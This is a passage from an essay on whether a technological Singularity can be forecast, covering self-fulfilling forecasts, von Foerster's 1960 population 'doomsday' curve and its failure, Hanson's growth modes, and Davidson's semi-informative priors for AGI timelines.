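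MacIntyre's argument suggests that the horizon is not new. Tenth-century scholars could not have described radio or antibiotics, because they lacked the concepts. The modest form of Vinge's claim is that we will soon be as ignorant of the next few months as they were of the next thousand years. The chess example limits this claim but does not refute it. We may be able to predict some physical limits and some broad results, but not the methods superhuman minds will use or, unless we know their aims, what they will choose to do.

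### Forecasts that change the future

A forecast about people can change how they behave. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the king in Greek legend whose father tried to escape a prophecy and so helped to bring it about. Popper's example was a forecast that share prices will rise for three days and then fall. If everyone believes it, they will sell on the third day, and prices will fall that day instead of rising.

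McDonough argues that Marx spoiled his own forecast in this way, because his published account of capitalism's weaknesses showed capitalists how to prevent the revolution. A Singularity forecast could also defeat itself by prompting precautions. Suppose a forecaster persuades governments that a Singularity will arrive by 2035 and that it will be dangerous. They restrict the largest computers, and no Singularity arrives by 2035.

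A forecast could instead fulfil itself through competition. If two companies each believe that the other will build an ultraintelligent machine by 2035, both may spend far more to get there first, and the spending may make the forecast come true. Popper began *Science*, a lecture on his own philosophy, with an epigraph from Anthony Trollope about a Mr Turnbull, who had predicted evil consequences and was now doing his best to bring them about. A forecaster who founds a company to build the machine he has predicted is also trying to make his own prediction come true, though he may expect the consequences to be good.

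Both effects make it harder to learn from the outcome. Suppose we think a forecaster's theory is as likely to be right as wrong. If nobody reacts to the forecast, the chance of a Singularity by 2035 is 70% if the theory is right and 20% if it is wrong. If the forecast starts a race, the chances rise to 90% and 80%. If it leads to strict precautions, the chance falls to 5% either way. The last two columns show how confident we should be in the theory after 2035. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values.

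| Reaction to the forecast | Chance if the theory is right | Chance if it is wrong | Confidence in the theory after a Singularity | Confidence if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20% | 78% | 27% |
| Race | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Precautions | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |

A correct forecast hardly supports the theory if there was a race, because the race would probably have produced a Singularity even if the theory were wrong. Nor does a missed date count against the theory if people took strict precautions. Even without a race or precautions, Jordan (1963) points out in *Philosophy and Ideology* that a successful prediction supports a theory only if the forecaster used the theory to make it. Otherwise, the prediction may have been a lucky guess.

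The millennium bug shows how hard it can be to judge a warning that people acted on. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits might fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent enormous sums on repairs, and very little went wrong. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the programmers exaggerated the danger. They can at least compare places that spent much less, many of which also had few problems. If a Singularity affected the whole world at once, there might be no such places to compare.

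A forecaster can reduce the problem by attaching conditions to the forecast, for example by predicting a Singularity by 2035 unless governments limit the size of computers. If they do limit it, the forecast is void rather than false. The forecaster has to state the conditions before the date, because almost any theory can survive if its supporters may add them later. McDonough gives the example of Marxists who expected the revolution to come first in the most advanced capitalist countries. When it came in Russia instead, some of them explained that Lenin's genius had sped up history, although their theory held that economic forces, not talented individuals, made history.

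## Can a long trend reveal a coming break?

Popper thought that we can extend a trend if we can explain it and name the conditions that keep it going. In *Doomsday* (1960), the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students at the University of Illinois, Mora and Amiot, tried to do this for the world's population. They had data on two thousand years of growth and an explanation for it. They calculated from their equation that the growth could not continue past Friday, 13 November 2026, when the number of people would approach infinity.

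That day has passed, so we can compare the forecast with the outcome, which is possible for very few singularity forecasts. The forecast was of a singularity in the mathematical sense and concerned people rather than machines, but Kurzweil and others have extended technology curves in much the same way.

### How growth can reach infinity on a date

A population that grows by 2% a year grows exponentially, doubling every 35 years. It adds more people each year than the year before, but the doubling time stays the same, and the population is finite at every date.

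Biologists usually expect a population's growth rate to fall as its numbers rise. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food, so their population follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that human populations might instead grow faster as they get larger. Because people can communicate and form coalitions, a larger population might protect itself better against hunger and disease.

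In the simplest version of this idea, the growth rate is proportional to the number of people, N. When the population doubles, its percentage growth doubles too, so it adds four times as many people a year:

dN/dt = aN²

Here dN/dt is the number of people added per year and a is a constant. It is easiest to see where this leads by following 1/N instead of N. The rate of change of 1/N is −1/N² times the rate of change of N, so the N² cancels and 1/N falls by the same amount, a, every year. Anything that falls by a fixed amount every year reaches zero on a definite date, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. If we call that date t₀, then

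N = 1 / (a × (t₀ − t))

This is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes half the time left before the date. Starting a hundred years before the date, the population takes 50 years to double, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into the hundred years.

The paper uses a slightly more general rule, in which the growth rate is proportional to N^(1/k). This gives N = K / (t₀ − t)^k, where K is another constant. If k is 1, this is the simple version. If k is very large, the size of the population hardly affects its growth rate, and the curve is close to an exponential.

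### Two thousand years on one curve

The authors collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and left out any that seemed to copy one another. They then found the values of K, k and t₀ that brought the curve closest to the estimates:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the equation is almost identical to the simple version. The root-mean-square deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7%, and the stated error in the date was 5.5 years either way. The fraction 0.87 does fall in the middle of November, but the error is far too large to identify a particular day. The choice of 13 November was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

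They thought their forecast fairly secure because it extended the data by only 4%, measured in years. But by their own formula, the population had doubled about five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and it would have to double infinitely many times in the next 69 years.

They also claimed that earlier rulers could have estimated the date using the same equation and the evidence of their own times. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of it, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. This resembles a hindcast, in which a forecaster uses only the data up to some past date and then checks the prediction against what followed. But these errors were measured against the 1960 forecast, since nobody then knew what would happen in 2026. The errors also shrank partly because the date was getting closer. Charlemagne and Elizabeth, eight centuries apart, would both have been wrong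 by about a quarter of the time remaining.

Besides, nobody at Charlemagne's court had an estimate of the world's population. Modern scholars estimated it for his time and have since revised their figures. The physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the current estimates in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) and found that the figures before 1700 follow a much slower curve, which reaches infinity in 3130. A forecaster using those figures in 1700 would have missed 2026 by about 1,100 years.

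The earliest part of the curve looks especially doubtful. The 1960 formula gives about 95 million people at the time of Christ, while Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the number at about 300 million. They add that all population statistics for past centuries come from some sort of statistical regression. A smooth curve may fit such figures well partly because the regression had already smoothed them.

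### When the population left the curve

The table below shows the year the population passed each round number and the formula's figure for the start of that year. Growth rates are yearly averages since the previous row. The dates up to 1999 come from Johansen and Sornette, and the last date comes from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

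| Year | Real population (billions) | Formula (billions) | Real growth per year | Formula's growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 1 | 0.8 | | |
| 1927 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.6 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 2022 | 8 | 37 | 1.3% | 7.8% |

For more than thirty years the formula's estimates were too low. It gave 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were already more than 4 billion. In 1987 *Science* published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, whose *Papers on World Population* lists it among the replies to the original. The formula matched the real population in about 1993, and SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates the failure from that year. After that the formula rose much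 too fast. It gave 6.9 billion for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion people, and 10.9 billion for 2010, when there were about 7 billion. For the start of 2025 it gave 96 billion.

On the day, the world population was about 8.3 billion, and a "Doomsday Conference" was under way in Vienna. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) describes the conference room as spacious.

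The problem showed up much earlier in the growth rates than in the totals. The formula required growth to keep getting faster, but it slowed after the early 1970s. In 1987 the total was still ahead of schedule, but anyone who compared the two columns could have seen that something was wrong. Johansen and Sornette date the highest growth rate, 2.1% a year, to 1970. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen puts the peak in the early 1960s, shortly after von Foerster's paper appeared. He told Popular Science that von Foerster had described the trend correctly just as it was ending.

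### A forecast with a condition

Von Foerster did not expect the forecast to come true. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he was using the equation to draw attention to a real problem: any population whose growth keeps accelerating is heading for trouble. The paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for the previous two thousand years. To stop that growth, he and his co-authors proposed a "peoplo-stat", a kind of population thermostat, which would cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time.

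The birth rate is now less than half what it was in 1960, so the historian Alan MacEachern thinks von Foerster may have been right after all. MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* describes a letter to von Foerster from a woman in Nova Scotia, who wrote that the population problem would soon solve itself if women could choose how many children to have. He replied that he agreed wholeheartedly, and he kept the letters until he died. But von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, never revealed that the paper was a trick. When demographers attacked it, he defended it in print as if he meant every word.

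The forecast assumed that the population would keep growing as it had. It did not, so the forecast is strictly void rather than false. That is a fair defence, but it would also excuse any other extrapolation, because every trend continues if nothing changes. The paper made a riskier prediction, "with considerable confidence", that technology would keep pace with the population for at least three more generations. So far people have indeed kept the world mostly fed.

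A Singularity forecast might prevent its own fulfilment, but this warning probably had little effect. If Cohen is right, growth peaked too soon after the paper appeared for the warning to have been the cause. The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that birth rates would probably have fallen even without the coercive campaigns that governments later ran in China and India.

### What the curve left out

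Ignoring migration, a population's growth rate is its birth rate minus its death rate. The 1960 paper used only the growth rate, so it could not show whether births or deaths were changing. According to Spears, growth sped up because fewer children were dying, thanks to better sanitation, better food and the discovery that germs cause disease. Women were not having many more babies. But death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer children.

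The same curve had at least two possible explanations. If larger populations organise themselves increasingly well, growth should keep accelerating. If instead the world was passing from high death rates to low ones, growth should accelerate for a while and then slow down. Both explanations fit a growth rate that rose until 1960, so even a careful fit to the population totals could not have shown which was right. Separate figures for births and deaths would have helped, and Spears says specialists at the time already knew such growth could not last.

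Biology alone would have ruled out the last few years of the curve. Roughly a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age. If every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year. The formula has growth passing that rate near the end of 2022 and reaching 53% a year by the start of 2025. The 24 estimates could not have shown this limit, because the population never came near it in the period they cover.

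The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse objects that von Foerster built the result into the equation. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) reports his general point that the way people construct a model limits what they can get out of it. His objection is nearly right, because the equation makes the population infinite at some date for every positive value of k, and no value makes it level off. But the estimates helped determine that date, and they could have given a very large k, which would have pushed it far into the future.

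The fit was still good evidence that growth had been faster than exponential, which someone forecasting exponential growth in 1960 would have missed. At the dates in the table from 1960 to 1999, the formula was never wrong by more than about 12%. Someone planning schools in 1960 could have used it for a decade or two. But those successes depended on conditions changing slowly and gave no reason to trust the formula in its last years, when the predicted growth would have required women to have more babies than they can.

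### Other curves through the same history

Johansen and Sornette fitted the population again with data up to 1998. A simple curve of the same general kind reached infinity in 2078. Adding oscillations that speed up as the date approaches brought the curve much closer to the data. The best version of this curve reached infinity in 2056, and another solution did so in 2079. When they repeated the fit without a few of the earliest or latest figures, most of the dates fell within ten years of 2052, although the data up to 1970 alone gave a markedly different result. They reported the date as 2052 ± 10. That margin of error includes the effect of omitting a few figures but not the choice of curve, which could move the date by more than twenty years.

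They also thought that the date marked a change to some new kind of society rather than an infinite population, and that the transition had already begun when growth slowed after 1970. They compared this to a coin spinning on a table. In theory it turns infinitely many times before it settles, but friction stops it a little earlier. The comparison makes sense, but it makes the theory hard to test, because faster growth before 1970 and slower growth afterwards both count as support.

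Their stock market forecast is easier to check. They fitted a similar curve to the Dow Jones index of American shares, with a critical date of 2053, and predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. It first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. To reach 100,000 on schedule, it would then have had to grow to two and a half times its value in about two years.

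Yakovenko used figures up to 2023 and plotted 1/N instead of N. Between about 1800 and 2000 the points lie almost on a straight line, which would reach zero in 2030. After 2000 they bend away above it. He therefore replaced the time remaining, 2030 − t, with

√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

In 1800 this makes hardly any difference, because 230 squared is much larger than 32 squared. But in 2030 the expression equals 32 instead of zero, so 1/N never reaches zero and the population never becomes infinite. It peaks at 8.23 billion and then declines. Yakovenko suggests that growth stopped accelerating because the time scale on which the population changes had shrunk to about the length of a human life.

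His curve fits the last three centuries well, including the slowdown, but its forecast looks wrong. Because the curve is almost symmetrical, the population falls nearly as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062, a loss of about 75 million people a year. Slightly more than 60 million people now die each year, so even if nobody had another child after 2030, the population could not shrink that fast unless deaths increased. The population, about 8.3 billion in 2026, may also have passed his maximum already, though he used World Bank figures, which run slightly below the United Nations' figures. The United Nations expects a peak in the mid-2080s.

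The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier used a curve in which population levels off and never declines. So people have fitted much the same history with curves that go to infinity, level off or fall steeply. The older figures hardly help to choose between them, because the curves differ mostly in the last few decades and in the future.

### From people to machines

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how the American historian Henry Adams began with the growth of coal mining and in 1904 proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general. He later applied the law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

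Adams wrote that the world's coal output had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. At that rate, people would have mined about 4,000 times as much coal in 2020 as in 1900, but they mined only about ten times as much. His prediction about thought can't be checked this way because nobody knows how to measure thought. An admirer could say that recent progress in artificial intelligence proves him right, and a critic could point out that most people's thinking didn't change unusually in 2025.

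Coal mining grew exponentially for a while and then slowed down. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argues against Kurzweil that this is normal, because exponential growth in nature is usually the beginning of an S-curve. The two are hard to tell apart early on. On a standard S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the rate is only a tenth lower than at the start, a difference that the scatter in most historical data would hide. So we can't tell from decades of exponential growth in computing power alone whether the ceiling is ten times the present level or a million times.

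Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. As Fisher and Severini explain, he thinks that when one technology slows down another takes over, so that a "cascade of S-curves" adds up to continuous exponential growth. The history of computing partly supports him, because engineers replaced mechanical calculators with relays, relays with vacuum tubes, and vacuum tubes with transistors and then chips. But we can't infer from these replacements how many more will follow. To predict that the cascade will continue, Kurzweil has to predict that somebody will invent each new technology in time, which is difficult for the reason we saw in Popper's argument.

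Modis had trouble with his own curves too. He once fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and found a ceiling of about 72% of the population, but internet use later passed that level. He was right that growth would slow, since use can't exceed 100% of the population, but knowing the shape of the curve didn't tell him where it would level off.

Predicting that machines will follow the same path as the human population requires explaining why the same causes would apply. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) finds that the 1960 curve describes about 290 years of industrial growth very well, but that a different pattern has held for the last six decades. The paper suggests that artificial intelligence may also leave its growth curve and avoid a singularity. But the population left the curve because parents had fewer children,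 which is little help in predicting how many chips a company will buy.

### Does economic growth point to a Singularity?

World output has also grown faster than exponentially over most of its recorded history, and in this case economists have a theory that might explain why. Johansen and Sornette describe a model that Michael Kremer published in 1993. He assumed that a larger population has more ideas and that people build new ideas on old ones, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the population. Better knowledge raises output. For most of history, he argued, the extra output fed extra people, who then had more ideas, while the average person stayed about as poor as before. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's equation.

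Kremer's version is better than the original because it shows where the process can break. The process needs extra output to lead to extra people. That link failed in the twentieth century because richer families had fewer children, even though people kept having ideas. His model also explains why isolated regions advanced at different speeds, with large Eurasia ahead of Australia and small Tasmania. That is evidence for the theory beyond the curve itself, though only a few regions were isolated long enough to compare.

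In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047. He didn't believe output would become infinite, but he thought the result was a reason to take explosive growth seriously. He argued that a long history of acceleration should make us doubt that the steady growth of recent decades is permanent.

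The researcher Ben Garfinkel examined the same question that year and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He found that the figures for the distant past were too unreliable to show whether growth had accelerated smoothly for thousands of years. He was confident only that it had sped up around the Industrial Revolution. There may therefore never have been a hyperbolic trend to extend, only a long period of slow growth, a sudden change, and then fast growth. The economist Robin Hanson had already fitted three successive exponentials to world output.

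The disagreement matters because the two histories give different reasons to expect a Singularity. If Roodman is right, growth tends to accelerate, and the recent slowdown needs explaining. If Garfinkel is right, we would need a particular reason to expect another sudden change, such as a machine that does the work of researchers. His criticism of the data seems to me the stronger argument, because a statistical model can allow for random shocks in history but not easily for estimates that were largely guesses. However, we still don't know whether growth was steady before the Industrial Revolution.

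Yakovenko's results favour a sudden change, at least for population. He found that population growth became four times as fast around 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels. Nobody could have predicted this change by extending the earlier trend. If the population had stayed on its old curve, there would be about 0.8 billion people today, a tenth of the actual number.

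## Which past changes resemble a Singularity?

Farming and industry each made the human economy grow far faster than the previous trend would have suggested. Anyone who asks whether this could happen again is reasoning from precedent and has to choose a reference class.

That choice is hard because every case belongs to several classes. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 60-year-old man is to die within ten years. He smokes, he swims every morning, and both his parents lived past 90. Smokers, swimmers and the children of long-lived parents die at different rates. This is the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn described in 1866. The insurer can partly avoid it by looking only at smokers who swim and have long-lived parents, if there are enough of them to estimate a death rate, but a forecaster who narrows the class in this way for a Singularity soon has no past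 cases left.

### Three classes and their base rates

We could compare a Singularity with the great economic transitions. There have been two in the last 10,000 years, which implies a 2% chance of one in any given century. But if we start counting two million years ago, with the first hunters, the chance falls to 0.01%.

Fisher and Severini report that economists often treat artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy as steam power and electricity did. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 such technologies, several of them from the twentieth century, so another is almost certain to arrive in the next hundred years. But only four of the 24 (domesticated plants, domesticated animals, the steam engine and the factory) belong to the two great transitions, so another general-purpose technology would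 probably not change the growth of the world economy much.

We could also compare Singularity forecasts with other predictions that the world as people know it is about to end. Followers of the American preacher William Miller, for example, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. Every such prediction that has come due has failed, which gives a base rate of zero. That is a little unfair, because nobody would be left to count a correct prediction that the world would literally end. People also tend to leave out successful predictions of great change, such as the atomic bombs in H. G. Wells's 1914 novel. If we include those, the rate is low but above zero.

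All three comparisons are reasonable. They give such different answers because one is based on the size of the change, another on the kind of technology, and the last on the kind of person who makes the forecast.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) is the most detailed attempt to forecast from the great transitions. Nobody measured world production until recently, so for figures covering two million years Hanson relied on the economic historian Bradford DeLong, who had estimated it from population on the grounds that consumption per person hardly changed for most of history. Hanson fitted 54 of these estimates with a series of exponential curves. The average error was under 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, though a curve with more adjustable numbers usually fits better.

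He gave rounder figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008):

| Way of life | Time for the economy to double | Number of doublings | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | 9 | |
| Farming | 900 years | 7 | About 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 10 by 2008 | 60 times |

If the next speed-up is between 60 and 250 times, the economy will double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's article instead gives a week to a month, which would roughly follow from the 6.3-year doubling time for industry in his earlier paper. Industry has gone through more doublings than hunting or farming did, so on this pattern the next transition is overdue. Hanson got a later date by also counting the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about 16 times before humans appeared. If industry also lasts about 16 doublings, it will end around 2075.

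Hanson also suggested how a transition might work. Something begins to grow quickly inside a slow economy while it is still too small to affect the total. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the economy took about a century to double. Most fast-growing activities slow down once the size of the economy limits them, but very rarely one speeds up the whole economy.

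He thought that machines able to replace human workers could do this next, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages. An improvement in farming or mining affects only a small part of the economy, but nearly everything needs human time and attention. Factories could also make such machines much faster than parents and schools can produce workers. His best guess was that engineers would copy human brains in software before they understood how to design a mind.

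Hanson complained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the magazine had made his opening a bit too bold. He had written that our grandchildren's economy "might" amaze us, and the magazine changed this to "would".

### How much can two transitions show?

Two cases can establish little about the size of the next speed-up. Suppose the next transition is of the same kind as the last two, so that all three speed-ups are random draws from one distribution. Each is then equally likely to be the middle one, so the next speed-up has only a one in three chance of falling between 60 and 250 times, even if everything else in Hanson's argument is right.

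We can also imagine a forecaster in 1700 who has Hanson's figures but knows of only one transition, from hunting to farming. The hunting economy doubled nine times before that transition, and the farming economy grew 250 times faster. She predicts that farming will also last for nine doublings, and that the next economy will double every 3.6 years. Farming lasted for only seven doublings, so her date for the next transition is about 1,800 years too late, and the industrial economy grows four times more slowly than she predicted. Her forecast is still better than assuming that the economy will keep doubling every 900 years.

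The results also depend on how the growth curves are joined. When Hanson added four exponentials together, the past speed-ups implied that the next economy would double in between 18 days and four years. He preferred a formula that lets an old way of life help a new one or compete with it. This gave a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, but it also implied that the next transition should have come in 1976 or 1996. In the December version of the same paper, Hanson (2000) wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" an economy that doubles in days.

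Hanson tried a hindcast, using only data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that world production would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold growth. His preferred formula predicted 22-fold growth. But industry was well under way by 1900, so the test could not show whether either method can predict a new way of life before it starts.

His preferred formula has since failed another test. It implied that industry would overtake the older economy in 2020, when the growth rate should be the average of the old rate and the new one. The old rate is almost zero, so the economy should have been doubling about every 12.6 years, or growing about 5.5% a year. It actually grew roughly 3% a year in the 2010s.

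The forecast of the next transition is much harder to test. A reader of *Testing My Growth Model* on Overcoming Bias complained that "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction. If growth took off in 2130, Hanson would be right, but most of his current readers would not live to see it.

A more cautious argument from the same history doesn't depend on these figures. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes an "ignorance perspective", on which we should give some probability to another large acceleration because growth has sped up a great deal in the past and we don't fully understand why. This seems right, but it doesn't support a particular date or doubling time.

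### Precedent or causes?

Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of 2008 arguing about how to use this history on the blog they both wrote for. Hanson defended the outside view, psychologists' term for judging a case by what happened in similar ones. People who reason from the details of their own case are often overconfident. For instance, the psychologist Roger Buehler and his colleagues found that students expected to take 34 days on average to finish their theses but took 56.

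Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works for theses because one thesis is much like another. Farmers and factory owners changed the economy with the same kind of brain that hunters had, whereas a machine that improved its own design would be changing the thing that does the inventing. He thought that when the cause of growth changes this much, we should reason about the new cause rather than expect the old pattern to continue. He accepted that such reasoning gives only rough conclusions, not exact dates or rates.

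Hanson answered that it is too easy to invent abstract concepts that make a conclusion seem inevitable. He wanted to rely on concepts, such as economists' theories of growth, that people had already tested on many familiar cases. Yudkowsky thought a single project might quickly outstrip the rest of the world, while Hanson expected many firms and countries to share in the growth, as they had shared in industrial growth.

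The atomic bomb lets us compare the two methods. In 1939, someone who knew only the history of explosives would have expected the next one to be slightly more powerful than the last. A physicist could calculate that splitting all the atoms in a kilogram of uranium would release more energy than ten thousand tonnes of TNT, so reasoning from causes gave a much better forecast. But physicists had already measured the energy from single atoms in the laboratory, so their theory also met Hanson's standard. In 2008, Yudkowsky had no comparable measurement of a machine improving itself.

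Each method depends on the other. We need some ideas about causes to decide that farming is a better comparison than William Miller's prophecy, and we need past cases to test those ideas.

### What do years of failure show?

Researchers have been trying to build a machine as intelligent as a person since the 1950s. Whether their failure makes success next year less likely depends on what we can learn from the failures. If you have 20 keys and know that one of them opens the door, each key that fails makes the next one more likely to work. But if you have no idea whether any of them fits, a long run of failures should make you doubt that you have the right bunch.

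The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for cases where we know nothing except the results so far. If something has failed to happen n times in a row, the chance that it will happen next time is 1/(n + 2). Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person, at no greater cost. Most people who forecast a Singularity expect something like AGI to come first, though AGI would not by itself be a Singularity.

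Davidson counted each year as one attempt, beginning with the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College that founded the field. There had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66. To find the chance by the end of 2036, we multiply the chances of failure in each of the 16 years:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

This is about 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI.

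But the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the very first year and 91% within ten. If we count months instead of years, the chance within ten years rises to 99%. Nobody who knew how long ambitious research projects usually take would have believed any of this. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a much lower first-trial probability, which we can write as 1/N. After n failures the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success at some point in the next m years is

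m / (N + n + m − 1)

His central estimate for the first-trial probability was 1/300. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is then 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%.

The table shows how this changes with the first-trial probability and the year we start counting failures. Davidson considered starting in 1800, because of the Industrial Revolution, and in 2000, when he estimates that computing power equal to a human brain's became affordable.

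| First-trial probability | Counting from 1800 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 7% | 20% | 43% |
| 1/100 | 4.8% | 8.9% | 11.9% |
| 1/300 | 3.0% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1000 | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

With Laplace's rule, the start date changes the answer sixfold. In the bottom row, the start date hardly matters, because someone who expected the search to take a thousand years learns very little from 20 or even 220 years of failure. The answer therefore depends mostly on the first-trial probability.

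Davidson had to take that from reference classes, which brings back the original problem. For ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, he listed 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years, and settled on about 1/300 after allowing for failures missing from the list. Mathematical conjectures gave about 1/170 and had the best data, but he considered them the least relevant because proving a theorem is not much like building a mind. Developments that transformed work and society gave an upper limit of 1/130, assuming there had been two. His figures therefore depend partly on a tiny sample, as Hanson's do.

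He also tried counting increases in the number of researchers or in computing power instead of years. Both have grown quickly, so his central estimate rose from 4% to 8% using researchers and to 15% using computing power. After weighing all the versions, he settled on 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

Davidson concludes that the failure to develop AGI so far is only weak evidence against it arriving soon. If the first-trial probability was 1/300, there was an 82% chance that the first 64 years would pass without AGI, so the failure should not have been surprising. Sceptics who give AGI a very low chance by 2036 need some other reason, such as a belief that the problem was always likely to take many centuries.

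The method's main weakness is that it counts only whether AGI has arrived. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, six more failures reduce the chance for the following year from 1/364 to 1/370, however much or little AI improved in those six years. Davidson acknowledged that his method leaves out evidence about how close we are to AGI, which some people consider the most important evidence. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, could not see what the "first trial" was supposed to be and called the approach useless.

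### Can a change have no precedent?

All these methods assume that some past changes are enough like a Singularity to be worth counting. In *History Begins in the Future* (2018), Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, a theorist of history, explains why many people doubt this. He distinguishes development from what he calls unprecedented change. Women gaining the vote was a development, because an existing group improved its position in steps that historians can trace. A thinking machine would be a new kind of being that didn't develop from any earlier condition. If people imagine the Singularity this way, a history of what came before can't explain it to them.

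Simon complains that historians habitually make new things look old. For example, they compare robots to the mechanical figures of the Middle Ages. When scientists warned that humans were changing the planet, a debate began over whether the change dated from the steam engine or from hunters 11,000 years ago. Simon thinks this habit discourages people from acting because it suggests that nothing much has happened. He has a point, but the comparisons can still be correct.

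Simon adds that "unprecedented" describes how we perceive a change, not the change itself. He also doesn't want us to ignore the past. He suggests that we think of history as a series of unprecedented changes, each bringing something that did not exist before. This is close to Hanson's series of growth modes, but Simon calculates nothing from his series and denies that it gives us knowledge of the future.

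Fisher and Severini argue that technical expertise can't settle whether artificial intelligence will transform society. They think it depends on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how long a period we should use for predictions, and whether innovation will keep accelerating. Surveys of experts still depend on these questions, because the experts bring their own assumptions. Most respondents to the surveys in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came from conferences that the surveys' creators had organised.

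Hanson's article shows that how growth appears to change depends on the period chosen. Between 1950 and 2003 the world economy grew fairly steadily, and even computers had no clear effect on the figures. Over 7,000 years there is one dramatic speed-up, and over two million years there are two. Experiments on machines can't tell us which of these periods to use. The economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead, so a pattern that appears only over millennia was of little use to him.

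Fisher and Severini go too far, though, when they say that none of their questions allows a scientific answer. They themselves cite a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. This measurement bears directly on whether innovation will accelerate.

Whether a Singularity would be unprecedented depends partly on how we define it. If we define it as a break with all earlier history, then nothing in earlier history can resemble it. But we can't learn from a definition whether such a break is possible, or whether any particular machine will cause one. And if no earlier change is any guide, forecasters can't cite thousands of years of acceleration as evidence that the break is coming.

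If "unprecedented" is instead a finding, somebody must have compared the Singularity with earlier changes and found it different. The comparison could also have found no difference. Farming was new to hunters, and Hanson points out that a correct forecast of either past transition would have sounded as fantastic as his own. The result may also vary between parts of the forecast. There are plenty of precedents for machines replacing workers, companies racing to build a new technology and power stations taking years to build, but none for a mind that can design a better mind.

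## What can theory show about an event without precedent?

When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody had seen one. Nine years later a team in Chicago started one at almost exactly the point where they expected it to begin. They had no precedents to count, so they based their forecast on theory and measurement. If a Singularity has no precedent either, its forecasters need similar theory and measurements.

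### How physicists predicted the chain reaction

Szilard was living in London when he read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed the idea of useful energy from atoms as moonshine. Physicists had discovered the neutron only the year before. Szilard realised that if one neutron hitting an atom released two more, the number of neutrons could keep doubling. He didn't know of any element that would do this. He suspected beryllium and later indium, but was wrong about both.

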